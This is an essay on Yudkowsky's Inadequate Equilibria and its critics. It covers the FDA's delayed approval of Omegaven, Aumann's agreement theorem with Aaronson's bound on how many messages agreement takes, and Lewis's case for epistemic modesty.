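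The six years may also be misleading. FDA's *CY 2018 CDER Drug and Biologic Calendar Year Priority Approvals* lists Omegaven as a priority review, which normally aims for a decision in about eight months. Omegaven's application number, 210589, is far higher than that of a rival emulsion, Clinolipid (204508), which has a filing date of January 2013 in FDA's *Cross Discipline Team Leader Review*. The agency numbers applications roughly in order, so Fresenius probably filed its successful application well after 2012. If so, most of the delay came before the FDA had a complete application to judge.

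The number of deaths caused by the delay is uncertain, because the evidence for Omegaven is weaker than the book suggests. Alexander reports that the Cochrane review found only one weak study of the relevant effect. A trial in Hong Kong stopped early. Drum says this was because the fish-oil group was so obviously doing better, while Alexander says it was because parents demanded fish oil for their own babies. The FDA (2018) based its approval on two studies that compared treated children with the records of earlier patients, and said that neither could show whether Omegaven was better than soybean oil or even as good. It approved the drug as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had the disease, so Drum was wrong to think that the approval covered prevention.

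Doctors who used Omegaven were more confident. Texas Children's Hospital said that nearly half of its babies with the disease died or needed a new liver before it had the drug, and that 85% survived long term afterward. That is a big difference, but some of it may come from other improvements in care. Gura's own team was more guarded. Chang, Puder and Gura (2012), in *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion*, reported fewer deaths but also concerns about giving fish oil as the only fat. Bharadwaj, Gohel and colleagues (2015), in *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion*, still found no consensus on how to manage the disease, which hardly fits Alexander's claim that "everyone knew how to stop it".

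The book's death rate looks wrong too. In Alexander's summary, about a third of the babies on the soybean emulsion died of liver or brain damage. But *Omegaven (fish oil triglyceride) from Fresenius Kabi*, in Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, cites a 2014 review in which 29.9% of newborns and children on intravenous feeding developed the liver disease. That is close to a third, but it is the share who fell ill, and many of them survived.

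Nobody in this history acted mindlessly. Knight thought the biggest problem was probably Fresenius's decision not to seek American approval, which he called idiosyncratic. But it was an ordinary commercial decision, since applying would have cost the company a good deal of money for a small market. A commenter called xyz asked why the head of the FDA hadn't waived the procedure. Knight doubted that the agency could, since Congress imposes many of its rules, and in any case it did make exceptions for individual patients. The main obstacle was that the only party able to apply had little to gain from it, while doctors and funders who might have pushed harder didn't believe the results. The book offers this kind of explanation, which fits this case better than Aaronson's does.

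Individuals did matter, but as the people who started the effort. Alexander counts four at the Boston hospital who had to be willing to try something odd: Gura, Puder, Jennings and a nutritionist who knew about the European product. If the chance of finding each such person in the right place is one in ten, the chance of finding all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If paperwork puts off half of such people, the chance falls to 0.05⁴, which is sixteen times smaller. Alexander made up these numbers, and such people may well seek one another out, which would improve the odds. But the calculation shows how an approval system could prevent a discovery without any official refusing a request.

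### Advice with the details removed

Aaronson's other criticism is that the last third of the book, which Alexander and Hanson also criticised, is noticeably worse than the rest. Yudkowsky retells conversations in which he gave people advice but leaves out what the conversations were about. Aaronson complains that the advice could be good or terrible depending on the missing details.

He is right, and one of his replies in the comments makes the problem look worse. A reader called pku31 said he wouldn't trust Yudkowsky's advice, because Yudkowsky sees everyone else's biases and never his own. Aaronson replied that such people can still be worth listening to, especially if you can predict from the topic where they are likely to be right. Readers often can't do that with the book's conversations, because they don't know the topic. If Yudkowsky wanted to protect his friends' privacy, he could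 have made up the details, as he did with Boomville.

Aaronson only partly agrees with Yudkowsky's advice about experiments meant to show that a theory or method fails. Yudkowsky says you should let its advocates state beforehand what they think it predicts, so that neither side can change the criteria afterward. Aaronson thinks advocates should have a say but not the final one, because they can always explain in advance why a result that everyone expects won't count against them. He grants that they probably know best how to use the theory, but he wants theories to be "rigid", a word he takes from the physicist David Deutsch, so that anyone can work out what they predict without consulting their authors.

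Yudkowsky's rule is less demanding than Aaronson fears. Advocates get to say what their theory predicts and are held to it, and critics can't test a crude version of the theory and announce that it has failed. The rule doesn't help when advocates always say that the theory predicts nothing in particular. In that case, the theory should get no credit when things go well, because it made no prediction that could have failed. It is easier to demand rigid predictions in physics, where anyone competent can do the calculation, than from a method of running a company or treating patients, where much depends on how well people apply it. For such methods, it makes more sense to consult the advocates first.

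The second dispute is about start-ups. Yudkowsky describes telling founders not to bother showing users a prototype until they have a hypothesis that the users' reactions could confirm or rule out. His chapter *Blind Empiricism* argues more broadly against trying things out as a substitute for thinking about what ought to happen. The advice has merit, because founders who haven't decided what would count against their idea can take almost any reaction as encouragement. If users are lukewarm, the founders won't know whether to blame the idea or the rough prototype.

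Aaronson sides with the founders. He thinks they should show users the product as early as possible, because the most useful reactions are often ones nobody thought to ask about. For example, users may never reach the website's clever features because they can't work out how to create an account. He says the same of science, where researchers often arrive at a hypothesis by playing with a system to see what happens. Another commenter, James B, had thought that Yudkowsky's older writing similarly neglected situations where you don't have a good idea of the possible outcomes.

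Aaronson has the stronger argument for a cheap prototype, since founders can spend an afternoon watching people use it and form their hypothesis afterwards. Yudkowsky's advice becomes more important as tests get more expensive and their results harder to interpret. The fish-oil story illustrates both. Gura found the effect after giving leftover Omegaven to the mice on a whim. But the doctors who then treated babies with it mostly didn't plan a comparison group in advance, partly because they thought it wrong to withhold the drug. After fourteen years, the FDA still couldn't say whether it worked better than soybean oil.

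## The case for deferring to other people's judgement

In October 2017, a few weeks before the book came out, Gregory Lewis published *In defence of epistemic modesty*, the fullest case for the view Yudkowsky attacks. Lewis argues that your confidence in almost any claim should follow the balance of opinion among people at least as good at judging it as you are, and that your own opinion should count for no more than any one of theirs.

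He starts with two people who have heard each other's reasons and still disagree. If they are *epistemic peers*, meaning that they are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the question, each is equally likely to have made the mistake, so neither should give their own opinion extra weight. On most questions you have many peers, and some experts know more than any of you. If this argument is right, your own reading of the evidence should hardly affect your conclusion. Yudkowsky accepts much of this for true peers but disputes how often you meet one.

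### Ideal reasoners who disagree

The mathematical support for modesty comes from a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. It concerns ideal Bayesian reasoners, who give every possibility a probability and revise it by the rules of probability as they learn more. Two such reasoners, Alice and Bob, start with the same probabilities (a *common prior*) for a finite set of possible states of the world, and each then learns something different. If their current estimates of the probability of some event are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows both estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then the two estimates are equal. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) gives the theorem in this form.

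In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), a talk at a summer programme for high-school students, Aaronson gave an example. Someone is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, with a 25% chance of each. Alice learns the person's sex and Bob learns their age. If the person is an old woman, Alice puts the chance that the person is a woman at 100%, while Bob puts it at 50%. They can differ because Bob doesn't yet know Alice's estimate. Once she announces it, he raises his to 100% too.

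The proof starts with the set of all states that remain possible given what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If Alice's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every state in that set, so it equals the probability of the event given that set. The same is true of Bob's estimate, so the two are equal.

People can reach agreement without meeting in the middle. Lewis quotes an example from Hal Finney, the majoritarian, in which two coins land out of sight and two people each learn how a different coin fell. Both coins are heads, so each person puts the chance of two heads at 50% and says so. Anyone who had seen a tail would have said 0%, so both now know that the chance is 100%.

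People can also agree and remain ignorant. If the same two people are asked whether the coins match, each says 50% whatever they have seen, so they agree at once and learn nothing, though either could settle it for the other by saying what they saw. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows more generally that in some games, players who exchange estimates until they agree still do far worse than they could have, although in simple enough games agreement guarantees a reasonable result. This matters for modesty because Aumann proved that ideal reasoners will agree, but a defender of deference also needs them to be right.

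### How much talking it takes

When Aaronson first learned of the theorem, he suspected it failed in real life because people would have to talk for an absurdly long time. He tried to prove this and found he was wrong.

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson studied a conversation in which Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability, without giving reasons. He proved that they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. He imagines people discussing the chance that unchecked global warming will raise the sea level by at least 30 centimetres by 2100, and agreeing within 1/4 with a probability of at least 3/4. Ideal reasoners could do that in 1/(¼ × 1/16) = 64 messages. To agree within 0.1 with a probability of 90%, they would need at most 1,000.

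The limit is the same however much Alice and Bob know. As they learn more, their estimates tend to move towards 0 or 1, which raises the average square of the estimates over all the ways the world might be. Aaronson showed that each message raises this average by more than δε² as long as the chance that their estimates differ by more than ε is greater than δ. The average can't exceed 1, because no estimate can, so they can exchange at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Alice and Bob can also say only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of giving exact figures, though this may take more messages by a constant factor. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives similar limits for people who estimate several quantities at once.

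Aaronson also showed how people with limited computing power could imitate this conversation, but the computing time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he admits that the method isn't practical. He calculates the risk δ using the probabilities that Alice and Bob share. If those probabilities are badly wrong, his result doesn't guarantee that they will agree quickly.

### Why people still disagree

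Real arguments don't look like this. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice says 90%. Most people in Alice's position would hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. An ideal Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because he will treat her figure as a summary of everything she knows. In his talk, Aaronson said the closest thing he had seen to this ideal was two mathematicians arguing furiously at a blackboard, who five minutes later were still arguing but had swapped sides.

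He considered four explanations for why this is so rare. People may be irrational or dishonest, or may not trust others to be rational and honest. They may not start from a common prior. Bayesian reasoning may be the wrong standard of rationality, an option he included only for completeness. Or the conversations may take too long, which his theorem makes much less plausible.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson blamed the assumption of a common prior, which he called "fundamentally misguided". He wrote that a Sunday school teacher is partly giving five-year-olds their prior, rather than leading them to update a prior over all possible religions. In the talk he paid more attention to a reply by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who argue that being born as yourself and not as someone else is just another fact you have learned. A thorough Bayesian should therefore have a prior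 from before learning it, when nothing distinguished one person from another. Aaronson didn't say whether this settles the matter, but he took from it that you should ask whether you would still defend an opinion if you had been born as someone else, and that disagreeing with an honest, rational person should trouble you as much as disagreeing with yourself.

Later work suggests that he was right to concentrate on the prior, because the other assumptions of Aumann's theorem can be relaxed considerably. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) has versions of the theorem for estimates that are only approximately common knowledge, and Pacuit (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describes others for people whose beliefs don't follow the ordinary rules of probability. Agreement is harder to reach without a common prior. In *Intrinsic Barriers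 and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a study of how people and AI systems might come to agree, the participants must first build a shared prior, and the number of messages this takes can grow with the size of the problem. Aumann's theorem is therefore a better guide for two colleagues with similar training than for strangers arguing about religion.

### Counting yourself once

Lewis mentions Aumann only in a note and relies on a simpler argument from symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After hearing all of each other's reasons, Adam puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice puts it at 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, only that they are peers. He should say 0.6, and over ten thousand such trees he would expect to do better this way than by favouring either of them. Lewis says Adam and Beatrice should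 do the same. If Adam moves back up towards 0.8 because the shape of the leaves still convinces him, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already part of his 0.8.

Lewis admits that simple averaging isn't quite the right rule, and Finney's coin example shows why. The example matters less for Adam and Beatrice, who have already shared their evidence and differ only in how they weigh it.

If people's errors are independent, averaging their opinions divides the typical error by the square root of the number of people. Averaging ten opinions cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. But people often make the same mistakes. If a quarter of the variance in each person's error comes from a bias they all share, the average of a hundred opinions still has about half the typical error of a single opinion.

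Lewis thinks people should defer almost entirely to experts. He compares a layman's brain to a sundial and the experts' to an atomic clock. Anyone who wants to dismiss the experts, he argues, has to answer "How are you better?" For example, political bias may well distort economics, but it distorts amateur economics too. He suggests that people who think they have an argument the experts missed should show it to the experts and see whether they change their minds.

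It is hard to choose which experts to defer to. Someone who asked in the early 1940s whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible would have heard no from specialists in explosives and yes from the physicists working on the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do, and the man answered, "Just no." Lewis, who puts the probability of God's existence at about 0.1, gives a fuller answer. He mostly discounts the majority, because people don't form religious beliefs independently of one another, and he discounts philosophers of religion, because believers may be more likely to enter that field. These adjustments are sensible, but to make them he had to use his own judgement about where religious belief comes from. Lewis concedes that working out the right consensus can start to look like ordinary reasoning about the question,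 and Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he wanted permission to do that kind of reasoning.

### What to tell other people

If everybody followed Lewis's advice and announced only their final conclusions, the advice would work less well. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam's estimate of 0.8, and then tells people 0.6. Charlie, another peer, has looked at the tree himself and thinks the probability is 0.4. He should arrive at (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.53. But he hears 0.8 and 0.6, so he gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. Adam's estimate gets half the total weight instead of a third, because it also makes up half of Beatrice's figure.

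This gets worse in a crowd. Suppose that a hundred people guess the weight of a cow in turn, with independent errors of the same typical size. If each person announces their own guess, the average is ten times as accurate as a single guess. Now suppose that everyone after the first person announces a mixture of their own guess and the average of the announcements so far. If the mixture is half and half, the final average is only as accurate as the average of 42 independent guesses. If people give 90% of the weight to the earlier announcements, it is no better than the average of two or three, and the first person's guess makes up about two thirds of it. One of Lewis's readers simulated such a crowd and found that individual announcements were most accurate at about 78% deference. So people who want their own answer to be right have a reason to defer, which makes the crowd learn more slowly.

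Lewis's remedy is to keep two estimates. One is what you believe *by your own lights*, from looking at the evidence yourself, and the other is what you believe *all things considered*, after allowing for everyone else's views. Lewis thinks you should usually tell people the first and act on the second. This also answers the complaint that modest people never discover anything, since you can spend years developing a theory that you think, all things considered, is probably wrong. Lewis quotes the example of Scott Sumner, the economist whom Yudkowsky followed on Japan. Sumner argues for his own views on monetary policy, but says that if someone made him dictator he ought to carry out the consensus policy.

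It's a good but demanding solution. Lewis himself suspects that many people can't devote their lives to an idea they expect to fail, and that much of the best research comes from overconfident people.

### How you would know you were the exception

Yudkowsky agrees that if two people fully understand each other and still disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. He acts on this with very few people, one of whom is his colleague Anna Salamon. They once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the time or money they have spent and can't get back. He wanted to write a careful script for volunteers, and she wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. She heard his reasons and wasn't persuaded. The script took two months and failed miserably. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard him out, and he extends a similar courtesy to the philosopher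 Nick Bostrom. But he says the world would look extremely different if the average person were like either of them.

He thinks you should spend most of your time on the question itself, such as Japan's interest rates, less than half on how reliable you and the authorities are, and very little on how well you judge reliability. In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people who use either to correct a real fault are liable to overcorrect.

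Yudkowsky also thinks he has evidence of his own reliability. He has studied probability theory and practised techniques against known biases, so he expects to do better than people who haven't. Defenders of modesty reply that any crackpot could say the same. Yudkowsky answers that a good reasoner uses all the evidence, including the details of their own training, and doesn't discard it because someone unreliable might offer something similar. He compares this with dreaming. Suppose a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams. If you could use only the fact that you think you are awake, you would have to conclude that you had a one in three chance of being asleep. In fact you can tell that you are awake, even though dreamers often wrongly think they are.

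He is right that you should use all the evidence, but the strength of a piece of evidence depends on how many unreliable people also have it. Suppose that half the people in your position are reliable, and that 90% of those feel that their training has made them so. If only 10% of the unreliable people feel the same, then having this feeling makes it 90% likely that you are reliable. If 60% of them do, the probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Being awake gives you the stronger kind of evidence, but having read a lot about cognitive biases may not.

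Robin Hanson presses this point in *Why Be Contrarian?*, his review of the book. He calls people *meta-rational* if they aim at accuracy and understand what disagreement implies about their own reliability. He accepts that some people may be more meta-rational than others and may have real signs of it. But he says Yudkowsky offers no evidence that training in probability or biases is such a sign in practice, or that it makes enough difference to justify the disagreements Yudkowsky defends. Someone who takes sides between experts must also be more meta-rational than the experts, which is much harder than being more meta-rational than the public.

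For this reason Hanson thinks *Inadequate Equilibria* is really two books. He admires the larger one, about how people can beat official advice by acting for themselves. A driver with a GPS can ignore road signs that officials put up to please local residents, and an investor can buy an index fund even if an adviser recommends more active trading. But reasonable people could agree about all these cases, so broken institutions don't explain why Yudkowsky's readers should expect to pick the right side when experts disagree. Yudkowsky needs them to have this ability because he expects them to use it often. By contrast, he thinks they will find a better answer for their own use only about once a year, and will substantially improve on what civilisation knows at most twice in a lifetime.

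Hanson suggests a partial link between the two books. If eminent experts won't admit that their institutions are broken, people willing to contradict them will be right more often. This helps in a case like the Bank of Japan's, where the incentives are fairly easy to see, but much less when both sides have careers and reputations to protect.

Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw its advocates outperforming him and accomplishing great deeds. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander calls these "very artificial goalposts", because the point of modesty is to avoid blunders. Alexander's father used to come out of every time-share presentation convinced that he should buy one. Each time, the family reminded him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it, and eventually he accepted that he was probably no exception. Not buying a time-share saves a good deal of money, but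 it isn't the kind of accomplishment Yudkowsky is looking for.

Yudkowsky also says that his readers are more rational than average. Alexander thinks this is probably true, but it doesn't help a reader who isn't sure. He compares the book to one addressed only to Warren Buffett that tells its reader to buy lots of shares because they are great at investing. The advice is fine for Buffett, but nothing in the book would show anyone else that they lack his skill.

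One way to settle this would be to look at results. In the discussion of his essay, Lewis credited the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, with one big success, on AI, and little else. He called the book's examples weak, because Yudkowsky had taken his argument about Japan from a recognised authority and the light bulbs had helped one patient. Lewis added that specialists in subjects such as free will and quantum mechanics tend to be unimpressed by the rationalists' answers, though another reader said this didn't match his experience of talking to physicists. Lewis is right about the examples, and both look weaker now than they did in 2017. His claim about specialists rests on his own impressions, and he admits that many of the philosophical questions may stay unsettled for a long time.

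Forecasting tournaments give a fairer test, because every prediction is eventually scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some people forecast better than others year after year, so it is possible to have good evidence that you are above average. One of Yudkowsky's readers, who had interviewed Tetlock, suggested that Yudkowsky enter a tournament. But he also pointed out that a careful average of many forecasts still beats almost every individual. Even the best forecasters therefore have reason to listen to one another, though not to everybody. However, tournament questions are mostly short-term and have definite answers, unlike most of the disputes in the book.

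Aaronson's review doesn't discuss any of this theory, although he had proved one of its best-known results. He comes closest in his answer to pku31, the commenter who distrusted Yudkowsky's advice. Aaronson wrote that a great many people see themselves as disinterested seekers of truth surrounded by the irrational. He thought that those interesting enough to read usually turn out to be right about this in at least a few cases, which is enough for him. This self-image doesn't make him agree with them immediately, but it doesn't put him off either.

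This is close to Lewis's advice about contrarians. He thinks the best of them are like venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance but wrong most of the time. If one of them attacks a consensus, you should become less sure of it without changing sides. A contrarian who is right one time in five is worth reading, even though each of his claims is probably false. Aaronson is more hopeful in one respect, because he thinks you can sometimes predict from the topic when a contrarian will be right. Yudkowsky uses his account of incentives to try to identify those topics. Lewis complains that the contrarians he has watched don't choose their topics that way, and take radical positions even where there is no good reason to think the experts are wrong.
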